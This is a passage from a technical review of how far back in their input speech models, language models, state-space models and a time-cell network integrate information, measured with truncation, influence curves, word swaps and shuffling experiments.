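For HuBERT, the geometric distance between the vectors levelled off with 4-second clips, while the errors of a linear phoneme classifier levelled off with 2-second clips. The classifier is less sensitive because a vector can move quite far without changing the predicted phoneme. Meng and colleagues estimate HuBERT's effective context at about 2 seconds on either side.

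Truncation removes the distant sound, while context replacement swaps it for other speech and keeps the input the same length. A truncated 200 ms clip starts and ends abruptly and is much shorter than the training examples, which were up to 15.6 seconds long. Some of the change may come from this unfamiliar input, so truncation could make the effective context look longer than it is.

### The relative-influence curve

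The second method uses derivatives. For an output frame t and an input frame τ, it calculates how much each number in the output vector would change if each number in the input changed very slightly. These derivatives form a table called the Jacobian. Meng and colleagues reduce the table to one number, the influence of frame τ on frame t:

s(t, τ) = √(sum of all squared derivatives of output t with respect to input τ)

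They then add up the influences for all pairs of frames that are the same distance apart:

S(σ) = sum of s(t, t+σ) over all frames t in all recordings

σ is the distance between the frames, negative for earlier sound and positive for later sound. They calculate S for distances up to 5 seconds in both directions and scale the values to add up to 1, so that they can compare layers whose outputs differ in size. The result is the relative-influence curve. If a layer used all 501 frames equally, the curve would be flat at about 0.002.

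In the trained models, the curve peaks sharply at the centre and is roughly symmetric, which supports the truncation method's use of equally long stretches before and after the frame. It falls so quickly that Meng and colleagues plot only 0.7 seconds on either side. The effective context can still be 2 seconds, because truncation removes all the distant frames together and many small influences can add up.

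Suppose a layer has two units, one that copies the central frame and one that averages all 501 frames. The central frame then has about 500 times as much influence as any other frame, so the plot shows a narrow spike. But the other 500 frames together have about half of the total influence, and cutting them off would clearly change the second unit.

Keshishian and colleagues' objection to using tiny changes in nonlinear networks applies here too. Meng and colleagues' truncation results partly address it, since truncation makes large changes and also shows that nearby sound matters most, but they report these results only for HuBERT.

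### The same architecture trained on different tasks

The comparison between DeepSpeech2 and auditory cortex left open whether the task determines how a network integrates sound. Meng and colleagues tested the task's effect on window length, but not on whether windows stretch with speech. They trained transformers with the same six-layer design on the same recordings, each to do one of three tasks at every frame: track the speaker's pitch, identify the phoneme or identify the word.

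In the final layer, the influence curve was narrowest for the pitch model, wider for the phoneme model, and widest for the word model, whose curve also had the lowest peak and the thickest tails. Because the architecture and the recordings were the same, the task must explain most of this difference. One would also expect this order from the durations involved, since identifying a word often requires hearing most of it.

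The word model got 26.2% of frames wrong and the phoneme model 12.4%. The curves therefore show how much context these models learned to use, which may differ from how much the tasks require. A better word model might use more context or need less.

### From layer to layer

To compare layers, Meng and colleagues reduce each curve to a score they call contextualization:

contextualization = 1 − S(0)

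S(0) is the relative influence of the central frame. The score is 0 if a layer's output depends only on the current frame, and it approaches 1 if the current frame has almost no influence compared with the other frames. They also considered measuring the width that contains a fixed share of the influence, but that width depended more than the score does on the threshold and on how far out they calculated the curve.

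In all three self-supervised models, contextualization rises from layer 1 to layer 7 and then levels off, but it stays below the supervised phoneme model's score. The influence curves of HuBERT's higher layers are close to the phoneme model's and much narrower than the word model's. Meng and colleagues suggest that this could explain why other researchers have found that self-supervised speech models represent the sounds of words better than their meanings.

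The truncation results differ slightly, in that HuBERT's effective context seems to increase at every layer. This trend is clear in the distances between vectors but less clear in the phoneme errors. Distances also get larger when a layer's numbers are larger, so comparing them between layers is risky. The scaled influence curves, in which the increase stops around layer 7, are probably better evidence.

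The score doesn't measure how far away the influential sound is. If the central frame has a relative influence of 0.2, contextualization is 0.8 whether the remaining influence comes from the ten nearest frames, within 100 ms in each direction, or from all frames within 5 seconds.

In the untrained control, a transformer with random weights, contextualization also rises with depth, although the influence curve stays narrow. This can happen if some influence moves from the central frame to its neighbours, or spreads very thinly over the whole recording. So a rising contextualization score doesn't by itself show that training lengthened the windows. The influence curves are stronger evidence, because HuBERT's widen with depth and the untrained network's don't.

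A linear classifier generally made fewer errors identifying phonemes and words from layers with higher contextualization. Phoneme errors fell steadily from the first layer. Word errors stayed high for the first few layers and fell only after contextualization reached a certain level, which fits the idea that recognising words takes a minimum amount of context. But deeper layers differ from earlier ones in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that context causes the improvement. The supervised models used more context than the self-supervised ones but made slightly more errors.

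The last two layers of wav2vec 2.0 don't fit the pattern. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda found other oddities near the end of this model, where the vectors suddenly vary along far fewer dimensions and become more sensitive to noise, pitch shifts and gaps in the sound. So the exception probably comes from wav2vec 2.0 itself rather than from a fault in the contextualization score.

### Running HuBERT on live speech

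If HuBERT needs only nearby sound, it should work on live speech, where most of the upcoming sound isn't available yet. Meng and colleagues tested this by sliding a limited window over the recording and identifying phonemes from layer 9. They didn't retrain the model or the classifier.

| Sound before the frame | Sound after the frame | Phoneme error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | All | 11.9% |
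| All | 400 ms | 12.5% |
| 2 seconds | 400 ms | 13.7% |

Removing sound more than 400 ms ahead had little effect. Limiting the history to 2 seconds raised the error rate by a further 1.2 percentage points, so HuBERT must benefit somewhat from sound more than 2 seconds back. An effective context of 2 seconds on either side means that sound outside it has little effect, and what counts as little depends on the application. For a live transcription system, a 13.7% error rate might be acceptable if it allows a short delay and low memory use, though the test covers phonemes, not words.

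### Shuffled context in audio transformers

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have used the two-context test on wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM, Whisper or a music transformer. The test should be feasible and would measure each unit's window in milliseconds, whereas Meng and colleagues' curves describe whole layers. Repeating it with stretched speech would show whether the windows change with the speed of speech, as they do in the later layers of DeepSpeech2.

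The closest experiment on a speech recogniser measures errors in the transcript instead of responses inside the network. In *Beyond the Utterance*, Flynn and Ragni (2026) trained Conformers, transformers with an added convolution in every layer, on podcast recordings cut to lengths between 10 seconds and 1 hour. On company earnings calls, which differ from podcasts, the word error rate with 21.8 minutes of context was 11.5% lower than the 10-second model's. Most of that improvement was present with 5.5 minutes of context. On other podcasts, context beyond 20 to 80 seconds made little difference.

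Flynn and Ragni had to rule out a simpler explanation for such improvements. Longer clips can reduce errors even if the model ignores distant sound, because they leave fewer words close to an edge, where context is missing on one side. For a model with 20 seconds of context, overlapping the clips to avoid these edges reduced the error rate from 27.6% to 26.2%.

They then kept the real context around each 20-second passage up to a certain distance and filled the rest of an hour-long input with random 20-second segments. Segments from the same recording hurt performance less than segments from other recordings. But when about 0.7 minutes of real context remained, a model with an hour-long input filled with shuffled segments from the same recording did no better than a model with only 0.7 minutes of context in total. So the order of distant speech, or its exact content, seems to matter.

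Flynn and Ragni also replaced the distant speech with synthetic speech in a single voice, so that only the words could help. Words from the same recording again did the least harm. A synthetic voice that resembled the real speaker's improved the results whatever the words were. The recogniser therefore adapts to both the vocabulary and the voice.

Minutes of context can be useful even though HuBERT uses only 2 seconds, because HuBERT never had more than 15.6 seconds of sound at a time in training and so couldn't have learned to use minutes. A little information from distant sound could also correct a few difficult words while barely changing the vectors, much as distant topic words helped Khandelwal and colleagues' LSTM.

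For music, Li, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Noise Lowers The Loss*, shuffled segments of 20 ms to 4 seconds in the input of MusicGen, a transformer that generates music. They measured its loss, which is higher when the model predicts the next piece of sound badly. Loss rose sharply when the shuffled segments were short but stayed near its normal level when they were long. Li and colleagues conclude that the model soon loses effective access to the earlier music and adapts to the new order.

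The loss alone can't establish this. In a related test with bursts of white noise, the loss spiked for only about 100 ms after each burst began. If a join between shuffled segments has a similarly brief effect, joins 4 seconds apart would affect only about 2.5% of the sound, so the average loss would hardly change. MusicGen might still respond to music from before the join even if that doesn't help it predict the next 20 ms.

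Some shuffling experiments measure how precisely sound must be timed for a network to recognise speech, rather than how far context reaches. In *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022) shuffled or reversed the sound inside short windows but kept the windows in order. Shuffling within windows of about 2 ms was enough to make speech unrecognisable to all the recognisers they tested, including transformers.

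### Context that changes a response without changing the category

A preceding syllable is well within HuBERT's 2 seconds, and wav2vec 2.0 has a similar influence curve. But sensitivity to a neighbouring sound doesn't guarantee that a model uses it as a listener would. Kirby, Krehan and Gubian (2026) tested this in *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* by keeping a Mandarin syllable fixed and changing the one before it. In Mandarin, pitch distinguishes words, and a low-falling tone starts higher after a syllable that ends high, which makes it resemble a high-falling tone. Listeners allow for this, so they hear the same ambiguous syllable differently depending on the preceding syllable.

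Kirby and colleagues measured whether wav2vec 2.0's vectors for a syllable with an ambiguous tone were closer to those for the low-falling or the high-falling tone. In a model with only self-supervised training, the preceding tone made no difference to this measure. In a model further trained on transcribed Mandarin, the preceding tone shifted the vectors slightly, but much less than it shifts human judgements. The measure can't detect changes that leave the balance between the two tones the same, so the preceding syllable may still have affected the vectors in the first model. Tests with classifiers trained to identify the tones did show some effect of context in both models.

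### Whisper and the sound that a layer retains

Meng and colleagues didn't test Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* (Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues, 2025) studied it with a different method, which tries to reconstruct the last half second of the spectrogram from a layer's output. In Whisper and WavLM, reconstructions from deeper layers were less accurate but extended further back in time, while HuBERT already retained a long stretch before its first transformer layer.

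This result for HuBERT looks different from the rise in contextualization between layers 1 and 7, but reconstruction measures which sound a linear model can recover from a vector, while influence measures which sound would alter the vector. Shimizu and colleagues also used a much larger HuBERT, with 48 layers, and their analysis can't detect anything beyond half a second. They suggest that HuBERT's position encoding, a convolution over neighbouring frames, spreads information before the first transformer layer.

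They also varied the input length from 0.5 to 30 seconds and tested how well the models accounted for brain responses related to word meaning. WavLM and HuBERT improved as the input grew to 5 seconds, and Whisper improved up to 30 seconds, possibly because its training clips were always 30 seconds long. However, the features used to represent meaning covered at most about 4.75 seconds of speech, so the limit for WavLM and HuBERT may come from those features rather than from the models.

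## Swapping single words in transformer language models

Swapping a single word can show how much that word contributed, whereas context replacement and segment shuffling change a whole stretch of input at once. Skrill and Norman-Haignere used word swaps on the smallest GPT-2, then repeated the main tests on LLaMA, a much larger language model from 2023, and on RoBERTa, which fills in masked words and can use the text on both sides of them.

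### One swap at a time

The inputs were 600-word sequences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts. The researchers removed all punctuation and capital letters, so only the words showed where a sentence began or ended.

For each swap, they used another masked-word model, BigBird RoBERTa, to find the five most likely words at that position other than the original, then substituted one of them. For instance, "the doctor read the letter aloud" might become "the doctor read the report aloud". The substitute fits the sentence, so the responses shouldn't change merely because a word looks out of place.

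GPT-2 can use only earlier words, so its responses before the swap stay exactly the same. From the swapped word onwards, the researchers measured how far each unit's response moved, in either direction:

θ(d) = average of |original response − response after the swap|, d words after the swapped word

They averaged the changes over many sequences and swaps, then divided the curve by θ(0), the change at the swapped word itself, which was always the largest. A value of 0.05 at a distance of 10 means swapping a word ten positions back changes the unit's response a twentieth as much as swapping the current word.

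In GPT-2's units, a word's influence fell steeply with distance at first and then more and more slowly, rather than ending abruptly as it does in the unit that averages three words. The decline was slower in later layers.

### An exponential and a power law

Skrill and Norman-Haignere fitted seven formulas to the units' curves and compared them on data they hadn't used for the fitting. This one was the most accurate in every layer they tested:

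influence(d) ≈ c · (d+1)^(−a) + (1−c) · e^(−b·d)

The b term is an exponential, which loses the same share of its value at every word. If b is 0.7, it halves with each word. The a term is a power law, which loses the same share each time d+1 doubles. If a is 1, it halves between d+1 = 10 and d+1 = 20, and again by d+1 = 40. Both terms start at 1, and c, which is between 0 and 1, is the weight of the power law.

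In GPT-2, all three parameters changed with depth in the direction that makes windows longer. The table gives the medians over units for the layers that Skrill and Norman-Haignere compared:

| Parameter | Earlier layer | Later layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| c, weight of the power law | 0.108 (layer 1) | 0.274 (layer 11) |
| a, rate of the power law | 1.022 (layer 3) | 0.512 (layer 12) |
| b, rate of the exponential | 4.386 (layer 2) | 0.697 (layer 6) |

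LLaMA's windows also lengthened with depth, mainly because the power law's weight increased, while the two rates changed comparatively little. RoBERTa's windows extended equally far in both directions, and combining the two sides gave trends similar to GPT-2's.

The formula is easier to understand with numbers in it. The two curves below mix medians from several layers, so they illustrate the change and don't describe any actual layer. The early curve uses c = 0.108, a = 1.022 and b = 4.386, and the late curve uses c = 0.25, a = 0.512 and b = 0.7:

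| Distance in words | Early curve | Late curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.064 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.074 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.024 |

A word 100 positions back on the late curve still has more than twice the influence of a word 10 positions back on the early curve.

Dividing by θ(0) could exaggerate this difference. If units in late layers respond less to the current word, the division raises every other value on their curves, even if earlier words affect them no more than they affect units in early layers. But it can't change the factor by which a curve falls between two later points. From 10 to 100 words, the early curve falls almost tenfold and the late curve only about threefold, so the windows do lengthen in later layers.

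### How much of the window is in the tail

Skrill and Norman-Haignere describe the change across layers as a shift from exponential to power-law windows. Although c stays low even in late layers, they point out that this is misleading because the power law has a much longer tail. In GPT-2's last layer, the power law contributes 20 times as much as the exponential when summed over the whole window.

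The two illustrative curves show the same effect. Words more than 100 positions back account for about 11% of the summed influence of all 600 positions on the early curve and 53% on the late one, though none of those words has much influence individually. The sum is only a rough guide to what would happen if all of them changed at once, because their effects could cancel out or reinforce one another.

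The early curve also makes the label "exponential" questionable. With b at 4.386, the exponential falls to about 1% of its starting value after a single word, so it describes little more than the response to the current word. Residual connections would produce such a spike. The power law provides more than four fifths of the early curve's value at a distance of one word, and nearly all of it beyond that. If typical early units resemble this curve, their response to earlier words follows a power law too, but a weaker and steeper one. The exponential covers several words only once b has fallen, as it has by layer 6.

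### Why the average might follow a power law

Each curve is an average over many swaps, and averaging can create a power law from something simpler. A power law has no natural length at which influence runs out, but finding one in these averages does not by itself show that late units combine all timescales at once.

Suppose the influence of each swapped word decays exponentially, but at a rate r that differs from swap to swap. A name that keeps coming up might have a low rate, and an adjective in passing might have a high one. If the rates follow the distribution e^(−r), the average influence at distance d is

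∫ e^(−r) · e^(−rd) dr = 1/(d+1), with r running from 0 to infinity

This is exactly a power law with a = 1, although no single word's influence follows a power law. Windows that break off at sentence boundaries could have a similar effect, because sentences vary in length and averaging would smooth out the breaks. Telling these possibilities apart would require the curves for individual swaps.

The long tail may also come from the text itself. Skrill and Norman-Haignere mention earlier work showing that the statistical dependence between English words declines with distance as a power law. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) found something similar for word order in ten corpora from six language families. Barenholtz measured how well a language model predicted 30 tokens from the middle of a document, given the preceding tokens either in their original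 order or shuffled. The advantage of the original order shrank roughly in proportion to 1/distance. The main results came from Llama-3.1-8B, and Mistral-7B showed the same pattern on the corpora both models processed.

A network that learned to predict such text would benefit from letting distant words keep a little influence. However, Barenholtz measured predictions and isolated the effect of word order, while a word swap changes the word itself. The two power laws needn't have the same exponent or the same cause.

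### Does influence drop at the end of a sentence?

Because the main curve depends only on distance, it can't show whether a window is position-yoked or structure-yoked. To find out, Skrill and Norman-Haignere joined five unrelated 12-word sentences into a 60-word sequence, again without punctuation or capitals, and recorded where each swap occurred.

They used only sentences made of single-token words because words at the end of a sentence tend to have slightly more tokens. They also chose substitutes so that the average distance between the original word and its replacement, measured in the network's input vectors, was the same at all 60 positions. Otherwise, differences in the size of the change could have made a swap at the end of a sentence seem more or less influential. These substitutes no longer had to be likely words, but the results were similar when they were.

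The result is a matrix for each layer, with columns for the position of the swapped word and rows for the position of the response. If only the distance between the two positions mattered, all cells on the same diagonal would have the same value. This was roughly true in early layers. In late layers, a triangle of higher values appeared for each sentence, because words had more influence within their own sentence than on the next one.

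To separate this drop from the effect of distance, the researchers compared swaps of neighbouring words, measuring each response the same number of words after the swap. Words 12 and 13 are the last word of the first sentence and the first word of the second. The researchers measure the response to swapping word 13 at word 16, and the response to swapping word 12 at word 15. Both responses come three words after the swap, but only the effect of swapping word 12 crosses the sentence boundary. If the response is 0.3 for word 13 and 0.2 for word 12, the boundary has reduced the word's influence by 0.1.

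The boundary measure repeats this comparison for several distances:

δ(k) = average over d of [Θ(k+d, k) − Θ(k−1+d, k−1)]

Θ(j, k) is the change in the response at word j after a swap at word k, and d runs from 1 to 11. At k = 13, every comparison is between a swap within a sentence and one across a boundary. At k = 14, both swaps are in the second sentence, and one of the responses falls in the third sentence only at d = 11. The measure should therefore depart from zero at boundaries and stay near zero elsewhere. It did so in late layers, but in early layers it stayed near zero throughout.

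The median drop at boundaries rose from 0.003 in GPT-2's first layer to 0.074 in its twelfth, and it also rose across the layers of LLaMA and RoBERTa. Skrill and Norman-Haignere call the measure an average, but their published formula is a sum. The formula also includes response positions before the swapped word, where GPT-2 can't show any change, so the version above follows their description in words. The increase across layers is clear under either version, but a drop of 0.074 doesn't convert directly into a percentage of a word's influence.

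δ stayed close to zero outside boundaries. Its rise at word 13 therefore doesn't seem to come just from the first word of a sentence being more influential than the last word of the one before, for example because it's often part of the subject. That extra influence would also make δ fall by about as much at word 14, where it would be on the other side of the subtraction.

Even in late layers, the windows align only partly with sentence boundaries. A swapped word's influence still depends on distance within a sentence, and some of it crosses into the next sentence. In Chien and colleagues' LSTM, by contrast, most units lost nearly all of the earlier context at a full stop.

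### Other lengths, other units and natural text

Five unrelated sentences of equal length are an unusual input, so Skrill and Norman-Haignere varied the design, using GPT-2 each time.

The boundary measure was similar for sentences of 8 and 36 words, so the effect is unlikely to depend on something that happens after about 12 words. Unlike stretching speech, which slows down the same words, this test lengthens sentences by using more words. Structure yoking therefore means slightly different things in the two cases. DeepSpeech2's late windows scale with the speed of speech, while GPT-2's late windows lose influence at a particular place in the text.

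The researchers also built sequences from six-word noun phrases that contained no other noun phrase. The boundary measure again increased across layers, so structures other than sentences also affect the windows. But a string of unrelated noun phrases isn't normal text either, and the topic also changes at each boundary.

Skrill and Norman-Haignere also tested natural text, using 84-word passages from paragraphs in the Brown Corpus, each with a 12-word sentence in the middle. The influence of earlier words dropped at both the start and the end of this sentence, and the drop was larger in deeper layers. It was somewhat smaller than with unrelated sentences, and the researchers suggest that a network integrates more across a boundary when the text continues coherently. If so, part of the drop with unrelated sentences probably came from the change of topic. The natural passages are therefore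 better evidence that the end of a sentence itself matters, although topics also shift a little between sentences in ordinary text.

### Paragraphs

If late layers organise text at several levels, a paragraph boundary should reduce a word's influence more than a sentence boundary inside a paragraph. Skrill and Norman-Haignere used ChatGPT-4 to write texts of three paragraphs, each with three 12-word sentences. Two of the eight sentence boundaries in each text are also paragraph boundaries.

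The drop was no larger at these two, though the researchers had expected it to be if integration were hierarchical. They suggest that ChatGPT-4's texts didn't always change topic clearly between paragraphs, which may have hidden a real effect.

This explanation is plausible because the input had no punctuation or other boundary markers, so a change of topic was probably the only sign of a new paragraph. The range of distances could also explain the result. If the researchers kept the range of 11 words, they compared only words close to the boundary. A paragraph-level window might appear 20 or 30 words back, where words from an earlier sentence in the same paragraph would keep more influence than words from the previous paragraph. A fairer test would use human-written paragraphs on clearly different topics and measure influence over longer distances.

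So far, the measure has detected boundaries between sentences and between noun phrases, but it has not detected a difference between larger and smaller boundaries. A drop at a boundary doesn't by itself show that the network has combined the preceding words into a larger unit.

### GPT-2 before training

In every layer of an untrained GPT-2, earlier words had the same influence at all distances. Only the current word had more influence, probably because of the residual connections. The boundary measure was close to zero throughout.

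One would expect these flat curves from attention with random weights. Random weights do not systematically favor any earlier word, so the network gives them all roughly equal attention. When 500 earlier words are available, each gets about 1/500 of the attention, and swapping one has nearly the same effect as swapping any other.

Before training, GPT-2's windows cover the entire input. Training shifts influence towards nearby words in every layer, but less so in the late layers, so the late windows end up longer than the early ones but shorter than they were at the start. In DeepSpeech2, by contrast, the late windows grew with training.

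The control shows that the architecture alone can't explain either the gradient or the boundary effect, but it doesn't show which part of the training matters. Skrill and Norman-Haignere conclude that the model learned both from the structure of natural language. A more direct test would be to train the same network on text with its words shuffled, which has the same vocabulary but no sentences.

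### When late windows look short

The word-swap results may seem to contradict *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, which also covers GPT-2 and found that recent words become more important in later layers. In the early layers, the last fifth of the positions received about 30 to 40% of the importance. In the last layer, nearly all the importance went to the final word before the prediction.

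The main reason is probably that "position" means different things in the two methods. The importance score for a word in a given layer is the contribution of the vector at that word's position. By a late layer, this vector also contains information that attention has brought in from other words. A transformer computes its next-word prediction only from the last position's vector in the last layer, so all the importance must end up there, whether that vector contains information about one word or a thousand.

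A word swap changes the input, so it traces influence back to the word it came from, even if the information has since moved. This makes it more relevant for measuring an integration window than the importance scores, which show where the information for the next prediction is at each stage.

### Predictions and punctuation

In the closest later experiment, *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, Liu and Ding (2025) measured windows from a model's predictions instead of its internal units.

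The researchers gave GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, a more recent family of language models, 100 words of text. They kept the last 1 to 20 words intact and deleted the earlier words, shuffled them or replaced them with random ones. They then measured how much the model's probabilities for the next word differed from those with the original text, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

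The difference shrank roughly as a power law as the intact part grew. It dropped sharply once the intact part included the whole current sentence, then levelled off. An untrained GPT-2 showed no such drop. The drop was about the same size in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and with 1,000 words of text instead of 100. This is the best evidence so far that sentence boundaries matter in larger and more recent models than those Skrill and Norman-Haignere tested.

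But the drop nearly disappeared when Liu and Ding removed the punctuation mark between the current sentence and the one before. When they kept the punctuation and replaced nouns and verbs with random ones, the drop shrank but didn't vanish. They conclude that the models recognise a boundary mainly from explicit markers, and much less from grammar or meaning.

Skrill and Norman-Haignere had found boundary effects in text without any punctuation, which is in tension with Liu and Ding's result. One explanation is that Liu and Ding removed a single mark from text that was otherwise punctuated normally. A model given text with full stops at the end of all the other sentences may treat a missing one as evidence that the sentence continues. In text with no punctuation, a missing full stop doesn't indicate whether a sentence has ended, so the model has to use other cues.

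Another explanation is that the late units change at a boundary while the predictions don't. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (He, Homan and Hinzen, 2026), which analysed how Qwen3-4B processes stories, gives some support for this. At the last word of a sentence, the path of the model's vectors from word to word became straighter, and the vectors varied along more dimensions locally. Whether a word ended a sentence helped to explain these changes even after the researchers controlled for grammatical load and differences in word meaning. It added much less to an explanation of how unlikely each word was under the model's predictions. The study covered only one model and didn't swap words, so it didn't measure a window.

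One could tell which explanation is right by running the word-swap test on three versions of the same sentences: with all their punctuation, with none, and with a single full stop missing. If the late units still show a clear drop when one full stop is missing, the difference between units and predictions is probably real.

Liu and Ding also tested other markers, including a comma followed by a word such as "and". This produced a clear boundary effect in both models for Chinese text, but in English the effect was weak in Qwen2.5 and absent in GPT-2. They suggest that the models learned to treat a comma as a stronger boundary in Chinese because it more often introduces a complete sentence. The English result resembles that of the LSTM, which kept some of its context after a comma and "and".

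Liu and Ding also ran a small version of the test on people. One hundred participants continued Chinese passages in which the sentence so far was 10 words long. As with the models, their answers depended less on the earlier text once the intact part covered the sentence, but the boundary effect was weaker. The sharpest change came when the intact part was nine words long, one word short of covering the sentence. Liu and Ding think people may have inferred where the sentence began without seeing all of it.

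### State-space and hybrid models

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published results from repeating the word-swap test on a current transformer, a state-space model or a hybrid of the two. LLaMA, from 2023, is the newest model whose windows have been measured this way. The test could be applied to these other models because it requires only a model's responses, not knowledge of its architecture.

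State-space models would be an especially useful case. Like recurrent networks, they store the past in a state that they update at every token:

state(t) = A(t) · state(t−1) + new input

*Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies designs in which every entry of A(t) lies strictly between 0 and 1, including the widely used Mamba. It proves that a token's influence on the output of one such layer decays at least exponentially fast. The upper bound on this influence shrinks at a rate that depends on the largest entry of A(t). If that entry is 0.999, the bound halves about every 693 tokens, so an exponential window can still be very long.

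They also calculated how much tiny changes to each token affected Mamba's later outputs. Influence fell exponentially with distance in models of several sizes, both before and during training. Nearby words therefore have more influence than distant ones in an untrained Mamba, while all earlier words have equal influence in an untrained GPT-2. A word-swap test on Mamba would need an untrained control, because a decline in influence with distance wouldn't show that the model had learned anything.

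The exponential decay affected retrieval from long documents. Wang and colleagues hid a false statement in a long document and asked models to retrieve it. The transformer Mistral-7B did about equally well wherever the statement was, but Mamba-Codestral-7B did worse when it was near the beginning. Deeper state-space models made better use of long contexts, up to a point. This suggests that the windows of state-space models may lengthen with depth partly because of their architecture. The results from untrained GPT-2 ruled out that explanation for GPT-2's layers.

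It would still be worth testing whether a trained Mamba has exponential windows for real words. The theorem sets an upper limit for a single layer, and the calculations used tiny changes instead of whole-word swaps. Averaging over swaps with different decay rates could also give Mamba's units a tail that resembles a power law over a few hundred words.

In hybrids, the window may depend on how the designer combines the layers. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) tested transformers in which some layers could attend only to a limited number of recent tokens and others to everything. Shorter limits tended to produce a stronger preference for recent tokens. In some versions, this was true even for random tokens, so it can't be a response to linguistic structure in the input. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*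 (2025) compares 21 models, including hybrids, but on properties such as the number of dimensions their vectors occupy, which don't show how far back a word can be and still affect a response.

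## Scrambling an artificial language whose structure is known

Skrill and Norman-Haignere found no extra drop at paragraph boundaries, but they couldn't tell whether GPT-2 was insensitive to the boundaries or ChatGPT-4's paragraphs were too alike. In an artificial language, the experimenter decides where every unit begins and ends. Sarkar and Howard's *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization* (January 2026) uses such a language and is the closest anyone has come to repeating Lerner and colleagues' scrambled-story experiment on a network.

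### The language

The language has nine letters, the digits 1 to 9. Three letters make a word, three words make a sentence, three sentences make a paragraph, and three paragraphs make a full sequence of 81 letters. Each level has only nine different units.

A word always starts with 1, 2 or 3, continues with 4, 5 or 6, and ends with 7, 8 or 9. The paper mentions the words 147, 267 and 357. The table below gives one set of nine words that includes these three and follows the rules, with the third letter in the cells:

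| First letter | Second letter 4 | Second letter 5 | Second letter 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 8 |

If a word starts with 1, its third letter can be 7, 8 or 9. Knowing only that the second letter is 4 leaves the same three options, but knowing both letters leaves one. Sarkar and Howard compare this to XOR, a logical operation whose result can't be predicted from either input alone. One of their figure captions says that the first two letters aren't enough to determine the third, but the text says they are, which fits a language with nine words and nine possible pairs of first and second letters. The same rule applies at the higher levels, so the first two words of a sentence determine the third.

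This language is easier than a natural one in two ways. First, the letters 1, 2 and 3 occur only at the start of a word, so they mark the word boundaries. Second, the order of letters within a word adds no information, since 7, 1 and 4 can only come from 147. Likewise, each position in a sentence has its own three possible words, so the word determines its position.

The network had to learn which of the nine full sequences it was receiving. One paragraph isn't enough to identify the sequence, because each position has only three possible paragraphs. If the network produces its output at the end of the sequence, it must therefore use at least one letter from before the last 27. So the task requires a long window somewhere in the network, but it doesn't require the network to represent words or sentences, since a few letters in the right places could be enough to tell nine fixed sequences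 apart.

### The SITHCon network

Jacques, Tiganj and colleagues (2021) introduced the network, SITHCon, in *A deep convolutional neural network that is invariant to time rescaling*. They based its memory on time cells, neurons that fire in sequence after an event. More of these cells represent the recent past than the distant past.

Each layer of SITHCon has a set of filters that record what its input was at different times in the past. A filter weights the input from each earlier step in proportion to

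(lag/τ)ᵏ · e^(−k·lag/τ)

The lag is the number of steps back, and the filter's time constant, τ, is the lag at which its weight peaks. The number k sets how narrow the peak is, and Sarkar and Howard used 15. A filter with a time constant of 10 gives at least half its peak weight to letters from about 7 to 13 steps back. For a time constant of 60, that range widens to about 44 to 80 steps, so the record is less precise about when older letters appeared.

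Each layer has 50 time constants between 1 and 81, each about 9% longer than the one before, so the record is logarithmically compressed. About 12 time constants cover lags of 1 to 3 steps, another 12 cover lags of 3 to 9, and so on up to 81. Each level of the language therefore gets about the same share of the memory.

The filters stay fixed during training. The network learns a set of kernels that detect combinations of features in this record. Each kernel scans every time constant and outputs only its strongest match, discarding how long ago the match occurred. The nine outputs are the input features of the next layer, which keeps its own record of them.

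All four layers have the same time constants. Sarkar and Howard would normally expect deeper layers to have longer time constants, but they kept them equal so that longer windows in deeper layers couldn't come from slower filters. They also wanted to explain how brain regions can have different integration windows even though each region contains neurons with many timescales. In this network, even the first layer can access letters about 81 steps back.

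### Shuffling and restoring the order

For the test, Sarkar and Howard joined nine sequences into a single text of 729 letters. They cut this text into blocks of one size, shuffled the blocks, and ran the trained network on the result. They did this 200 times for each block size:

| Letters per block | What a block contains | Number of blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a letter | 729 |
| 3 | a word | 243 |
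| 9 | a sentence | 81 |
| 27 | a paragraph | 27 |
| 81 | a sequence | 9 |
| 243 | three sequences | 3 |
| 729 | the whole text | 1 |

They then put the responses back in the original order, so that each one lined up with the response to the same letter in the intact text. Lerner and colleagues had done the same for sentences and paragraphs.

For each layer, Sarkar and Howard made a similarity matrix by correlating the layer's nine outputs at every moment with its nine outputs at every other moment. They made one matrix for the intact text and one for the restored responses, then correlated the two matrices rather than the responses themselves. The window is the block size at which this correlation falls to half its maximum, interpolated between the sizes they tested.

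Comparing the matrices gives longer windows than comparing the responses directly. Each entry in a matrix describes two moments, so it can change if the response at either moment changes. Suppose a layer averages the last W letters and the letters are independent. The correlation between the matrices is then roughly the square of the correlation between the responses. A direct comparison reaches half its maximum with blocks of W−1 letters, but a comparison of matrices needs blocks about 1.7 times as long. Every layer is measured the same way, so this shouldn't affect their order, but the window isn't a count of the letters that a layer uses.

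### The windows of the four layers

The first layer's window was about 3^0.2, or 1.2 letters, and the fourth layer's was about 3^4.3, or 113 letters. The paper gives no figures for the second and third layers, but plots them between these two. On a logarithmic scale, the four windows lie close to a straight line, so they grow roughly exponentially with depth.

From the first layer to the fourth, the windows grew by a factor of about 4.5 per layer on average, while units in the language get three times longer at each level. So the layers don't correspond one to one with the levels, even though there are four of each. Four points are also too few to establish that the growth is exponential, especially since the fourth falls slightly below the line.

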